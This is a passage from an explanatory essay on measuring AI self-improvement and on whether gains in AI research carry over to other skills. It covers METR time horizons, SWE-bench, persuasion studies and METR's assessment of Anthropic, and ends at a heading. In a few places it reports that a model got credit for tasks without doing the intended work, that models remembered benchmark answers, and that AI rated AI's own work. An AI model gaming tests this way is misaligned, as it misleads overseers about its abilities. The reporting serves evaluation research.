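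Under this limit, a system can still measure a stronger successor, but running more copies of itself as judges reduces the number of ground-truth labels it needs by at most half. It also needs new labels for each successor, since a judge's bias may change from one system to the next. If the labels come from experts or slow experiments, collecting them adds to the time each generation takes.

This result is about accurate estimates. Selection can work without them as long as the judge's bias does not reverse the order too often. Dorner and colleagues also note that larger savings are possible when judging is much easier than doing the task. Research may be such a case, since the NeurIPS agents' reviewers found faults that the agents could not repair. But finding faults in bad papers does not show that a reviewer could recognize a paper better than any it could write.

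### Where new ground truth could come from

Expert labels are already scarce for ordinary software. In *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026), a study of AI judges for self-improving agents, human experts had scored only 15 of the 54 code-quality cases. A model calibrated on those 15 labeled the other 39, so a judge's agreement with the full set was mostly agreement with another model. Better statistics can get more information from existing labels. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026), for example, accounts for how often a judge accepts bad answers and rejects good ones instead of treating its verdicts as true.

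Shadow evaluations produce new ground truth whenever researchers have an unpublished paper and are willing to review an agent's attempt at the same question. Each one takes days of an expert's time on top of the months spent on the original research. InnovationEval needs a recent discovery that the model has not seen, and later models may have read about it during training. Both methods compare AI with work that people have already done. If an agent found something much better than the human authors had, the authors might recognize it, but comparing it with their own paper would no longer show how good it was.

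Researchers could also make test cases by planting a serious flaw in a sound study. They would then know which flaw a reviewer should find and rank as most important, a judgment the NeurIPS agents lacked. Planted flaws may be easier to spot than natural ones, so a reviewer that did well on these tests might still miss natural flaws.

Experiments can answer questions that no person can answer in advance. An AI reviewer could predict which of two research ideas will work better, and an experiment would then show whether it was right. With enough computers, a laboratory could run thousands of day-long experiments in parallel, so the number of predictions it could check would grow with computing power instead of the number of experts. A reviewer with a good record would deserve some trust, even when judging ideas that nobody at the laboratory could have had. But its record would cover only ideas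 that a day-long experiment can test.

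## Whether gains in AI research carry over to work that is hard to score

A laboratory can compare two training methods on its own computers in a day, but it has no such quick test of whether a new model would run a hospital well or win an election. Many people who expect an intelligence explosion still expect an AI that masters AI research to master nearly everything else soon afterwards. Clark (2026), a co-founder of Anthropic, believes in *Automating AI Research* that we are living in the time when AI research will become fully automated, and that the world will then enter a "nearly-impossible-to-forecast future". Chalmers's restated argument needs a similar assumption, that a capacity people care about increases along with the self-amplifying one.

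### Reed's argument

Reed (2026), in *The Goodhart Singularity*, rejects this expectation. Tom Reed, a former GovAI researcher, accepts that AI may take over AI research. He doubts that a data center full of automated researchers, largely cut off from the economy, would soon learn to cure Alzheimer's disease, design tiny military drones or manage a large company. His argument has four premises:

1. Nobody gets good at most things without practice.
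2. For most skills, the data that a model would need for practice does not exist.
3. Simulation cannot supply it.
4. Isolated AI researchers could not tell whether a successor had improved at tasks they cannot observe.

He concludes that AI will have to learn most jobs by doing them in the real world, which is slow and expensive. A system that improved itself using only benchmarks would only appear to approach superintelligence.

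Reed supports the first premise with the uneven abilities of current models. A model may outscore Stanford law graduates on the bar exam and still lose at tic-tac-toe. If models were gaining one general ability, he would expect their skills to rise together, but they seem to get good at whatever they practice. Much of that practice happens in reinforcement learning environments, which are artificial tasks with built-in rewards. According to Mechanize, a company that makes them, each one takes an engineer about a week to build and fixes a single observed failure. Reed admits that such training may generalize better than this suggests, but thinks AI companies would have shown it by now if it did.

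The second premise rests on the difference between describing a task and doing it. The internet has plenty of advice about negotiating but few step-by-step records of negotiations. Reed compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. Code is an exception, because the text of a program is the work itself. He asks how well models would program today if the internet had never existed, and thinks AI is in a similar position for most tasks. Better sample efficiency (learning more from the same data) does not help if there is no data.

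Reed borrows his argument for the third premise from the economist Friedrich Hayek. Customers' preferences become known only when they choose, so a simulated market would have to contain preferences that nobody has yet revealed. Reed calls this point speculative and compares it to his experience with the board game *Twilight Imperium*, in which he plans for weeks and finds his plan useless within five minutes of a twelve-hour game.

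This premise is too strong as he states it. Pilots learn from flight simulators even though a simulator cannot reproduce the exact weather of a future flight. Similarly, an AI could still learn something about selling from a simulated market that was wrong about many customers, if someone occasionally checked whether the lessons held up with real customers. How often they would have to check is a question about measurement, which the fourth premise covers.

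### Missing data and missing measurement

Reed uses the word "signal" both for examples to learn from and for judgments of the result. A developer can have either without the other. AlphaZero, the successor to AlphaGo Zero, taught itself chess in the same way, starting with no data and using the rules to score its games. Suppose instead that a company had ten thousand hours of recorded negotiations but no way to tell which negotiators did well. Its model could learn to imitate the negotiators, but nobody would know whether the next model had surpassed them.

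The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel worries mainly about missing data. In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, he argues that models have improved mostly because companies gave them more and better data. He estimates that a person takes in about 200 million words by adulthood, while leading models train on tens or hundreds of trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words). He also describes reinforcement learning as a way to make data: a model produces many attempts, and a verifier picks out the good ones. But this works only if the model sometimes succeeds, so companies pay hundreds of experts per skill to write examples.

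Larger models would not close the gap in data efficiency between AI and humans. In the usual equations, a model's error includes one term that shrinks as the model grows and another that shrinks as the data grows, and in a well-balanced model the two are about equal. An infinitely large model would eliminate the first term, so the second could double without raising the total error. Because the data term shrinks slowly as data is added, letting it double cuts the data needed by about nine tenths. Patel gives the same factor of ten, but puts the human advantage at a factor of thousands to millions.

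Measurement requires much less contact with the world than training does. Suppose one model closes 50% of its sales and its successor closes 55%. About 1,600 sales calls for each model would reliably show which is better, by the formula for comparing two systems on separate samples. Training a model to sell might take millions of attempts with present methods. A much better learning algorithm could remove most of that need for data. A company would still have to measure the model's performance, but it could do so with a few thousand phone calls, which is far less than deployment throughout the economy.

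### Code that passes its tests

Reed's main evidence that measurement fails is that human maintainers would reject almost half of the SWE-bench solutions that "AI auto-graders" accept. The figure comes from METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), where a PR, or pull request, is a proposed change to a software project. The grader in that study was an ordinary set of software tests, not an AI.

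METR asked four people who maintain three of the projects in the benchmark to review 296 AI-written changes, without telling them who had written each one. The maintainers also reviewed 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. They approved only 68% of these, so METR treated 68% as a perfect score. A model scored 50% if they approved 34% of its changes. Even after this correction, the models scored about 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. Some of the rejected changes did not solve the problem or broke other code, while others worked but were badly written.

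Reed goes further and says that developers can raise SWE-bench scores "without increasing actual merge rates". But METR's trend line for maintainers' approvals also slopes upward. It rises 9.6 points a year more slowly than the line for the tests, though the standard error is 5.5 points and the difference was not statistically significant among models that were the best of their time. The online post *Are LLMs not getting better?* disputes even that slight upward slope. The data cover only five models, the newest of them Claude Sonnet 4.5, so they can hardly settle whether approvals are rising.

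The study is good evidence that test results overstate how useful a model's code is. It is weaker evidence that relying on tests would misdirect a self-improvement loop, because selection only requires that higher-scoring models tend to be better. The maintainers judged GPT-5's code noticeably worse than that of Anthropic's models. A developer looking only at test results could have missed this difference, but four maintainers were enough to reveal it. METR also warns that the agents, unlike human programmers, could not revise their work after feedback, and it does not claim to have found a fundamental limit.

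### Lossy self-improvement

The AI researcher Nathan Lambert raises a related objection in *Lossy self-improvement*, a 2026 essay in Interconnects. He accepts that models are improving themselves but expects friction to make the progress look more linear than exponential. AI agents are already good at lowering a single number, such as a model's error on a fixed test set, but Lambert points out that a model that scores better on tests may not be more useful to people. He says the best researchers make many ideas work together and watch many measures at once.

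This is harder because a change that improves the measured skill can damage others. If each such change had a 5% chance of seriously damaging each of twenty other skills, and these risks were independent, only about 36% of the changes would seriously damage none of them. An agent that checks only the measured skill would also keep the other 64%. Lambert says that over 90% of the difficulty in the last stage of training is in gaining the final 1–3% of performance, especially without making the model worse at other tasks.

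This objection is weaker where the other skills also have tests, because an agent could run twenty-one tests instead of one. It also matters less if the only aim is a better AI researcher. Lambert doubts that progress toward even this narrower aim is easy to measure, because a model that gets better at some things does not necessarily get better at building models. His earlier Interconnects essay, *State of play of AI progress*, describes how laboratories decide that a benchmark is within reach and then put all their effort into it. The resulting graph is steep, but he does not think it shows intelligence "rocketing".

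His other reasons would apply even with perfect measurement. If a tenth of the work must wait for a few people's judgment, even ten thousand agents can't speed up the whole tenfold. People in the company also have to decide who gets billions of dollars' worth of computing.

### The case that other abilities will follow

The *Takeoff Forecast* that accompanies AI 2027, a scenario of rapid AI progress, estimates how long the step that Reed disputes would take. The step starts from an AI vastly better than any human at AI research and ends with one much better than any human at *every* cognitive task. The forecast estimates that this would take 95 years at the speed of human research, or about four and a half months with AI making progress 250 times as fast.

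However, the estimate is very uncertain, with an 80% range of 2.4 years to a million years of human-speed work. At a constant 250-fold acceleration, that work would take between three and a half days and 4,000 years. The acceleration would increase as the work progressed, but the range still includes both an almost immediate spread to other abilities and one that nobody now alive would see. The dispute with Reed is about which part of this range is realistic.

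Reed attributes a similar view to Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. According to Reed, Amodei thinks that progress in AI research will make other abilities almost trivial to acquire, and that biology could advance 50 to 100 years in a decade. That would be a five- to tenfold speedup, far below AI 2027's figure. Reed says that when Patel pressed Amodei on whether reinforcement learning generalizes, Amodei answered each time with a weak analogy to how early language models generalized from text.

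Forethought, a research organization that studies the transition to advanced AI, gives a fuller reply in *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026). It divides progress into three phases, in which AI first learns to do AI research, then rapidly improves its own software inside a data center, and then learns thousands of jobs in the wider economy. Forethought accepts that missing data might significantly delay the first phase, but expects only moderate delays in the other two.

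For the middle phase, Forethought argues that AI research is unusually easy to observe because an AI company does this research in its own offices. The company can study each failure closely, then write tests and build practice tasks to match. This is a good reply to the claim that the loop could not run at all, though the agents that wrote unconvincing NeurIPS papers show that some parts of research remain hard to judge. Forethought's argument does not show that ability at AI research will carry over to medicine or politics.

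The statistical case for such a loop also rests mostly on things that are easy to measure. Eth and Davidson (2025), in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, find that software has probably improved fast enough to make up for the growing difficulty of research. Because improvements like the one from GPT-3.5 to the more helpful ChatGPT are hard to measure, they track efficiency instead, as other modelers of self-improvement do. For instance, image-recognition programs in 2017 needed an eighteenth of the computing that 2012 programs needed for the same results. Such figures are little evidence of whether a better AI researcher would also be a better doctor. Another essay, *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, attributes the experts' disagreement to flawed data and models.

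### Whether learning carries over when skills do not

Forethought agrees with Reed that trained models generalize badly. For example, a network trained on chess cannot play Go. But the same training method can produce a Go player, as AlphaZero showed, and the network design that engineers developed for text also works for images, sound and robots. Similarly, the human ability to learn evolved among hunters on the savanna, and people now use it to learn string theory. The automated researchers would therefore need to invent a method that lets an AI learn medicine as quickly as a student does, rather than learn medicine themselves.

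This answers Reed's first two premises better than his fourth. If the new method learns from as little experience as people do, the scarcity of data matters much less. But every game AlphaZero mastered has exact rules and a definite winner, so its success shows only that a learning method can carry over from one scored task to another. People are a stronger example because they learn jobs without a score, though it usually takes them years of practice among colleagues who correct them.

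Forethought proposes that the researchers evaluate their method by developing it on some digital tasks and testing it on others. A method developed on coding and mathematics might have to learn *World of Warcraft*, specialized accounting software and an old government computer system. The researchers would measure how quickly it learned each one, add a few real-world tasks and keep revising the method until it did well on all of them.

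Epoch AI's *The future of AI* reports on EBR-bench, a test of learning on the fly in which leading models played the board game *Earthborne Rangers* thirty times. They scored far below expert humans and did not improve with practice. The benchmark shows that outsiders can measure this kind of learning without a theory of intelligence.

Reed anticipated the proposal and argues that one cannot judge a learning algorithm without a diverse set of real problems for it to learn, which evolution had and an isolated data center would lack. Forethought replies that the range of digital tasks is already vast and that AI could widen it. If a new method learns faster than the old one in all of twenty unfamiliar digital tasks, Laplace's rule of succession gives a 21/22, or about 95%, chance that it will also learn faster in the next. That estimate is sound if the next task is using another piece of accounting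 software, but much less so if it is calming a frightened patient, because a computer could set and mark all twenty of the earlier tasks.

The disagreement is therefore about whether real work differs from digital work more than digital tasks differ from one another. The few real-world tasks in Forethought's proposal are disproportionately important because only they provide direct evidence on this question. The researchers would also have to keep finding new tasks, because repeatedly using a task to revise the method would tune the method to that task too.

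### A test case in persuasion

Persuasion is a useful test because it happens in people's minds, where no program can check the result. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments that compared AI with human persuaders over 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after a text conversation with an AI or a human who argued for it. These conversations typically lasted about 14 minutes. For a baseline, others chatted with an AI about something unrelated.

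The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. They chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second study, 43 of them returned after spending eight more hours with a coaching tool that showed what the AI would have said in their place.

| Human persuaders | Change in agreement (points) | AI's lead (points) |
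|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Winners of a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The researchers instructed commercial models, including versions of Claude, GPT and Gemini, to supply information, rather than training them to persuade. Earlier experiments had identified this strategy by measuring its effect on people, so the researchers used a real-world score only to choose the instructions. Models can also be trained on such a score. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), researchers trained models on the 9,000 most persuasive conversations from an earlier round and used another 56,283 to build a reward model that predicted changes of belief. This training could substantially increase persuasiveness.

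The AI in the 2026 experiments beat the experts without being trained for the task. The companies may have trained their models on something related, since people who rate answers could favor convincing ones. The experiments cannot show how much that contributed, but a large part of the skill probably carried over from general training in language and knowledge. This counts against a strict reading of Reed's first premise.

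Speed explains much of the lead. The AI wrote 294 words per message in under a second, while the debaters took about a minute and a half to write 54. When Hackenburg and colleagues held the AI to roughly human length and speed, the number of checkable claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Matching elite debaters at their own pace is still impressive for a system not known to have been trained for the task. But persuasion by text fits Reed's exception for work done in words, and writing quickly would help less in nursing or managing a factory.

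The experiments also show how much time and money measurement in such a field takes. The difference between coached debaters (1,081 conversations) and the slowed-down AI (1,396) had a margin of error of about 1.6 points. Reducing that to half a point would take roughly eleven times as many conversations, about 27,000 in all. At 14 minutes each and the study's rate of £12 an hour, paying participants would cost about £76,000, not counting the surveys. An AI company could afford that for every new model, and it might have the results within days because an AI can hold thousands of conversations at once.

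A test that takes days would measure only the immediate effect of persuasion. When Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A developer who wanted lasting persuasion would have to wait months for each result or rely on the early score. Previous research had also found that a change of opinion is not a reliable sign of a change in behavior, so in a separate experiment on charitable giving, the researchers told the AI to stress what each donation achieves. The AI raised donations from a £1 bonus by 21 pence over the baseline, compared with about 7 pence for professional canvassers. About four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new decision to donate.

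Participants were also bad judges of truth. Their sense that the other side had made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of false claims in the conversation. A loop that selected for persuasion would produce more persuasive systems, but people's agreement would not be evidence that those systems were right.

### Signals from systems already in use

AI companies have contact with the outside world through the hundreds of millions of people who talk to chatbots every week. Reed acknowledges that companies can learn from their own use of AI in coding and some legal, marketing and communications work. For other work they depend on customers, many of whom don't share their data. Forethought notes that suppliers of business AI now win contracts by promising never to train on a client's data.

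Forethought expects money to overcome this reluctance. An AI company could pay a client more than its data is worth to the client, or promise to use the resulting model only in the client's business. If a thousand people in each job recorded their screens and wore cameras for four months, they would produce about 300 years of experience for each job. That would be plenty for an AI that learned as efficiently as a person. Forethought guesses that AI could automate most work in competitive industries within a year of the software explosion.

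*A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, gives reasons to expect a longer wait. AI companies already spend billions of dollars a year on outside data, but Peter McIntyre, whose firm builds training environments for them, says that a shortage of human experts slows the work. His firm needs specialists in attacking AI systems, and the supply of good ones is limited. He says that recordings of experts at work are probably too unstructured for current methods. Reed told the site that even if every employee of the chipmaker TSMC wore a camera, it would take months to collect enough data to begin, and the first attempt would fail. He expects such obstacles to add several years.

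He also extended his argument to AI research itself, which requires skills people learn on the job, such as research taste and running huge computing clusters. This is a bolder claim than his essay needed. If it is right, the loop may start late or run slowly, whatever happens in the rest of the economy.

Forethought replies that a handicap can slow an explosion without preventing it from accelerating. Suppose that rounds of improvement would take 12 months, 6 months, 3 months and so on. If missing data makes each round 50% longer, they take 18, 9 and 4.5 months, and the total rises from two years to three. But the handicap has to stay the same from round to round. If each new system were harder to judge or to supply with good data, so that rounds took 1.5 times as long, then 3 times, then 6 times, every round would take 18 months and progress would not accelerate. Forethought argues that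 the handicap should stay about the same, since every new technique arrives without a body of human writing about it. Forethought would be surprised if missing data more than doubled the length of the software explosion.

Reed agrees that the need for deployment would cause a delay. He thinks superintelligence is possible and that the world will almost certainly look very different in fifty years. His argument is therefore much stronger against a fast takeoff than against an intelligence explosion over any timescale. It is especially strong against a secret takeoff, because a company that had to deploy its AI in hospitals, banks and armies to improve it could hardly hide its progress.

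### What each side predicts

If Reed is right, an AI company could automate its research and its internal scores could rise sharply while its models remained poor at jobs from which it had no data. AI would get good at one industry at a time, roughly in the order that companies gained access, and the owners of useful data could charge a great deal for it. On Forethought's view, abilities outside AI research may lag at first and then catch up together, because one improvement in learning would help with all of them. The price of large data sets might then fall, since AI would need no more examples to learn a new job than a person does. Lambert would expect returns to shrink as companies added more agents, even in AI research.

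One could test the first two predictions by giving each new model an unfamiliar job and measuring how much practice it needs to reach a professional standard. The models' failure to learn *Earthborne Rangers* favors neither side, because Forethought also expects AI to learn inefficiently until well into the software explosion. Reed's view would gain support if models still needed a lot of practice after AI had taken over most AI research, and Forethought's view would gain support if they came to need only about as much as people do, even for jobs that no laboratory had been able to simulate.

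## Whether laboratories and outsiders can measure the acceleration

To find out whether Reed or Forethought is right, people will have to measure successive AI models from the outside. A self-improvement loop can run without these measurements, but forecasters need them, and so does a company that promises to take precautions once progress reaches a certain speed. They need a scale, because saying that progress has doubled in speed requires comparing the size of this year's gain with last year's, whereas a developer choosing between two candidates only has to know which is better.

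### Time horizons and their ceiling

The best-known scale of this kind is METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled human. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress* explains that models used to master each benchmark so quickly that researchers had to replace it, and scores on the new test could not be compared with scores on the old one. METR combined three sets of tasks and ranked them all by how long they take human experts. The easiest are single steps of software work that take 1 to 30 seconds, while some of the hardest are research problems on which most experts make progress in eight hours.

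METR then runs a model on the tasks and fits a curve to its successes and failures:

odds of success = (h / t)^s

Here t is the time a task takes a human, h is the model's 50% time horizon (the task length at which it succeeds half the time), and s is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. For Claude Opus 4.5, The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives a 50% horizon of 4 hours and 49 minutes and an 80% horizon of 27 minutes. These figures imply that s is about 0.58. On that curve, the model would complete about 72% of one-hour tasks and about 33% of sixteen-hour tasks.

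Because the curve is so flat, a small error in the success rate causes a large error in the horizon. The upper limit of the estimate for Opus 4.5 was over 20 hours, which METR attributed to limited test data. The problem gets worse when a model can do most of the tasks. Suppose a later model with an equally flat curve solves 8 of 12 sixteen-hour tasks. Judging by these tasks alone, its horizon would be about 52 hours, but solving one more would raise the estimate to about 105 hours.

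In 2026, leading models reached the limit of what METR's tasks could reliably measure. In May, METR estimated the time horizon of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and said that its tasks could not reliably measure anything longer. Adding longer tasks is slow because someone has to measure how long each one takes an expert.

Cheating also made time horizons harder to measure. In its June evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol, METR found that the model sometimes got credit for a task without doing the work the task was meant to test. The model's horizon is 11.3 hours if such attempts count as failures, 71 hours under an intermediate treatment, and over 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks, if they count as successes. Each choice is open to objection, because a model that cheated might have solved the task honestly if it had tried, but nobody saw it do so. The highest figure is about 24 times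 the lowest, or about four and a half doublings. At one doubling every four to seven months, the gap between scoring rules equals between a year and a half and more than two and a half years of progress.

A developer choosing between two candidates would probably still learn which was more useful by scoring both under the strict rule. These figures are much less helpful to a forecaster who needs to know how long a project the model can complete.

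### Faulty tests and a combined index

Tests can also be wrong without any cheating. In February 2026, OpenAI published an audit of SWE-bench Verified, a 500-task version of the coding benchmark that had guided the Darwin Gödel Machine. The company examined 138 tasks that models often failed and found that at least 59.4% of them (about 82 tasks, or 16% of the whole set) had faulty tests that rejected correct solutions. OpenAI also found that leading models had seen some of the problems during training. Epoch AI rated the benchmark "Flawed" in September.

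Faulty tests lower scores by rejecting correct solutions, while familiar problems raise the scores of models that remember the answers. Both faults matter most near the top of the scale, where a model may pass a test that rejects other correct solutions because it remembers the original answer. A self-improvement loop could still rank candidates with faulty tests, since the tests would hold back all of them to some extent. Faulty tests do more harm to a graph of progress over time, which may flatten because the models are running out of tasks they can fairly be expected to pass.

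One remedy is to combine many tests, so that no single one matters too much. Epoch's Capabilities Index does this by estimating an ability for each model and a difficulty for each benchmark from all the available scores:

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a is how sharply the benchmark separates weak models from strong ones. The index can compare old and new models that were tested on different benchmarks, as long as a chain of models and benchmarks connects them. It has therefore remained in use as individual benchmarks have become saturated. The common scale covers only the abilities that the benchmarks test.

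The units are partly a convention, as they were with chess ratings, so "twice as fast" has no meaning until someone has chosen a scale. By Epoch's rule of thumb, which Naam cites, five points on the index correspond to one doubling of METR's time horizon. If a model line gains 10 points one year and 19 the next, progress measured in points is 1.9 times as fast in the second year. If its horizon was one hour at the start, it rises to 4 hours in the first year and about 56 in the second, so progress measured in hours gained is 17 times as fast. Even a steady 10 points a year would look like a fourfold acceleration in hours. The point scale is a sensible choice because past progress was fairly steady on it.

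On these scales, there has been some acceleration. Epoch AI tested four measures against a single straight trend from 2023 onward and found strong evidence of acceleration in three, including the index and the logarithm of METR's time horizon. The best fit had separate trends for reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, and for other models. The reasoning models improved two to three times as fast. Other curves fitted almost as well, so Epoch could not give a precise rate. Recent changes are even harder to detect. According to Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Claude Opus 4.6 was slightly above the trend for 50% horizons, but well within the margin of error.

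### How much AI speeds up research

Good's argument requires AI to cause some of the acceleration, which a graph of progress can't show. The most direct test is an experiment. In early 2025, METR ran one in which it randomly decided, for each task, whether open-source programmers could use AI. The programmers believed AI had made them about 20% faster, but it had made them about 20% slower.

METR tried again with newer tools, but by then many programmers didn't want to work without them. METR's February 2026 update reports that they held back the tasks on which they expected AI to help most, and that some of the most active users of AI were probably missing altogether. Suppose that AI saves 75% of the time on half of a programmer's work and 10% on the other half, for an average of 42.5%. If the programmer submits only tasks of the second kind, the experiment finds a saving of 10%. METR concluded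 that its estimate was probably a lower bound and that the bias would grow as AI improved. It has since abandoned the design. (The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, may also have discouraged people from taking part.)

Surveys avoid this problem but rely on people's impressions, which the first experiment showed to be unreliable. METR's *Featured Research* summarizes a survey of 349 technical workers, whose median estimate was that AI had made their work 1.4 to 2 times as valuable. METR is skeptical of figures that large. The survey report distinguishes value from speed because AI often speeds up work that nobody would otherwise have done. A researcher may now make ten charts in the time one used to take but need only two of them, so the value of the work rises less than its speed.

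In July 2026, METR's Thomas Kwa, who had also worked on *Catastrophic Goodhart*, tried to infer the speedup from what people produced. Anthropic had reported that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. Kwa assumed that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI did not help with anything else. In the simplest economic model, a researcher's total output then rises by a factor of

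U = M^β = 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8,

where M is the increase in code and β is the share of time spent on coding.

The estimated rise in total output hardly depends on how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. If it can't, researchers will have moved their time away from coding, so AI must have sped up coding by much more than eight times to produce that much code. The speedup must have been smaller if extra code can make up for other work, because researchers will then have spent more time coding. Kwa found that total output rises by a factor of 2.75 to 3.1 in most plausible cases.

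The weak point is the assumption that a line of code is worth as much as before. The rough central figure from METR's first experiment was that AI needs 1.83 times as many lines to do the same job. If that is right, one version of the model puts the increase at only 1.8 to 2.1. Researchers may also be writing programs of little use because it has become easy, or because they enjoy it. Kwa chose 2.5 as a reasonable central estimate. He said that others at METR disagreed, and that Claude had checked the mathematics but no other human had.

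Even if Kwa was right, AI progress as a whole would have sped up by less, because research also needs computing power. He cited a formula by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which research speed is proportional to labor^0.55. By this formula, a 2.8-fold increase in researchers' output makes research 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed takes a 3.5-fold increase. This may explain how Anthropic could say in April that AI was still well short of doubling its pace of progress in a sustained way, even though its programmers were producing so much more code.

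### What Anthropic measures

Anthropic's R&D Automation Index, the source of the 26% figure for August 2026, measures how much of the work AI does. The scale runs from AL0 (no AI involvement) to AL5 (full autonomy), according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The 26% is the share of work at AL4, where AI can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt under human oversight. AI at least collaborates on over 90% of the work, and Anthropic found no area where it was fully autonomous.

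This index is a poor measure of how much AI speeds up research. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, research would speed up by only about a third. But people and AI collaborate on a much larger share of the work, and that share may contribute most of the acceleration.

Anthropic also used its own models to assign the ratings, and it acknowledges the risk of having AI evaluate AI's work. If a newer model rated the same work more generously than an older one, the index would rise even if nothing else had changed. People could detect this by rating a random sample of the work themselves each time. More generous ratings alone probably can't explain a rise from under 1% to 26% in six months, but the exact figure is less certain than the fact that the index rose.

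In September 2026, Anthropic still reported no sustained twofold acceleration. It estimated a speedup of at least 1.5-fold in the documentation for Claude Opus 5.5, according to Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*.

### METR's study of Anthropic

Six weeks later, on 5 November, an outside group, METR, published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, which gave a higher figure. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff had worked on it for eleven weeks, with about fifteen interviews and access to internal data on benchmarks, training, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic provided free use of its models but did not pay METR, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

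METR's main finding is that Anthropic is likely improving its models "on well-specified tasks at around twice the rate" of March 2024 to October 2025. Dean Ball, who works at OpenAI but was writing for himself, quotes it in his newsletter Hyperdimensional. METR based the finding mainly on AECI, Anthropic's version of the Capabilities Index, and on evidence it could not publish. The estimates vary with the method.

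| Basis of the estimate | Speed relative to the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Anthropic's earlier figure, without the newest internal models | 1.7 |
| METR's main estimate from AECI | 1.9 (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR's alternative ways of analyzing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 |
| METR's overall judgment | about 2 (1.3 or 3 would not surprise it) |

METR offers two explanations for why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later growth look faster than it was, or Anthropic may tune its models less to benchmarks than its competitors do.

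The main estimate also depends on models that the public has never used, so outsiders would have lacked some of the most important results even with perfect benchmarks. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development* lists three such models that finished training between July and October 2026. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's estimate is higher than the 1.7 that Anthropic published with Claude Haiku 5.5 because it includes such models. Mowshowitz points out that someone who looked only at released models could argue for a single jump in ability, with no lasting change in the rate of progress.

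An average over a year also doesn't show whether progress kept accelerating during that year. The rate of progress might have jumped to 1.9 times its old level and stayed there, or risen steadily from its old level to 2.8 times that level. Both give an average of 1.9, but only the second looks like the beginning of an explosion. METR mentions signs that some growth rates have risen further in recent months, which slightly favors the second.

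To attribute the acceleration to AI, METR had to rule out other causes. It was confident that growth in training compute had not sped up. It guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the present acceleration, though other causes had probably played a large part in late 2025. In informal polls, employees said that Anthropic's best internal model made them about twelve times as productive. METR considered this very weak evidence, because people had put little effort into their answers and a company doesn't speed up as much as its individual employees do. METR saw no sign of a serious bottleneck in the next twelve months, but it had little confidence in this conclusion because its view of the bottlenecks had changed several times during the study.

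### Redactions and the growth of computing

Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, including the reasons for attributing the acceleration to AI. In a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and might also show competitors how to go faster. He accepted that the redactions make it harder for others to check METR's work. His reason is plausible, but the redactions leave readers with METR's judgment instead of an argument they could examine. METR acknowledges this and adds that the evidence had several plausible interpretations.

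Later studies may be easier to check. CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models* reports that in October, Anthropic gave six METR employees roughly the access its own risk assessors have. The employees may publish without prior approval, but Anthropic can remove some details, including some about how its models are built.

Ball reports that David Holtz of OpenAI and Seb Krier of Google DeepMind criticized the study's lack of rigor or pointed out that Anthropic's spending on computing seems to be growing even faster than its capabilities. Ball also objects that METR ruled out faster growth only in training computing. AI agents that write code and design experiments use inference computing, which runs finished models, and every leading company has increased its inference computing enormously since the earlier period.

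AI's contribution can still be real if this objection is right, since those agents are AI, but the objection matters a great deal for what happens next. A company can get more AI labor by building better models or by buying more chips to run the ones it has. If it stopped buying chips, only the first source would keep growing. So the pace could double while inference computing grows rapidly, even if the loop is too weak to sustain itself.

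Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the study, thinks the finding implies an enormous speedup of human researchers. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (2026), she reasons that AI progress comes from computing power for training as well as from better algorithms. If training computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms must improve two to three times as fast to double the pace of overall progress. Finding better algorithms takes both labor and computing power for experiments. If the two are equally important, labor must increase four- to ninefold, the square of that figure. Discoveries also get harder over time, so Cotra suggests that the present speedup may be around tenfold.

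This is close to the employees' estimate of twelvefold, but that agreement is weak support because METR had good reasons to distrust the polls. Under the formula Kwa used, the same doubling requires only a 3.5-fold speedup of researchers. These estimates are still too far apart for anyone to infer researchers' productivity reliably from the speed of AI progress.

### What "well-specified" leaves out

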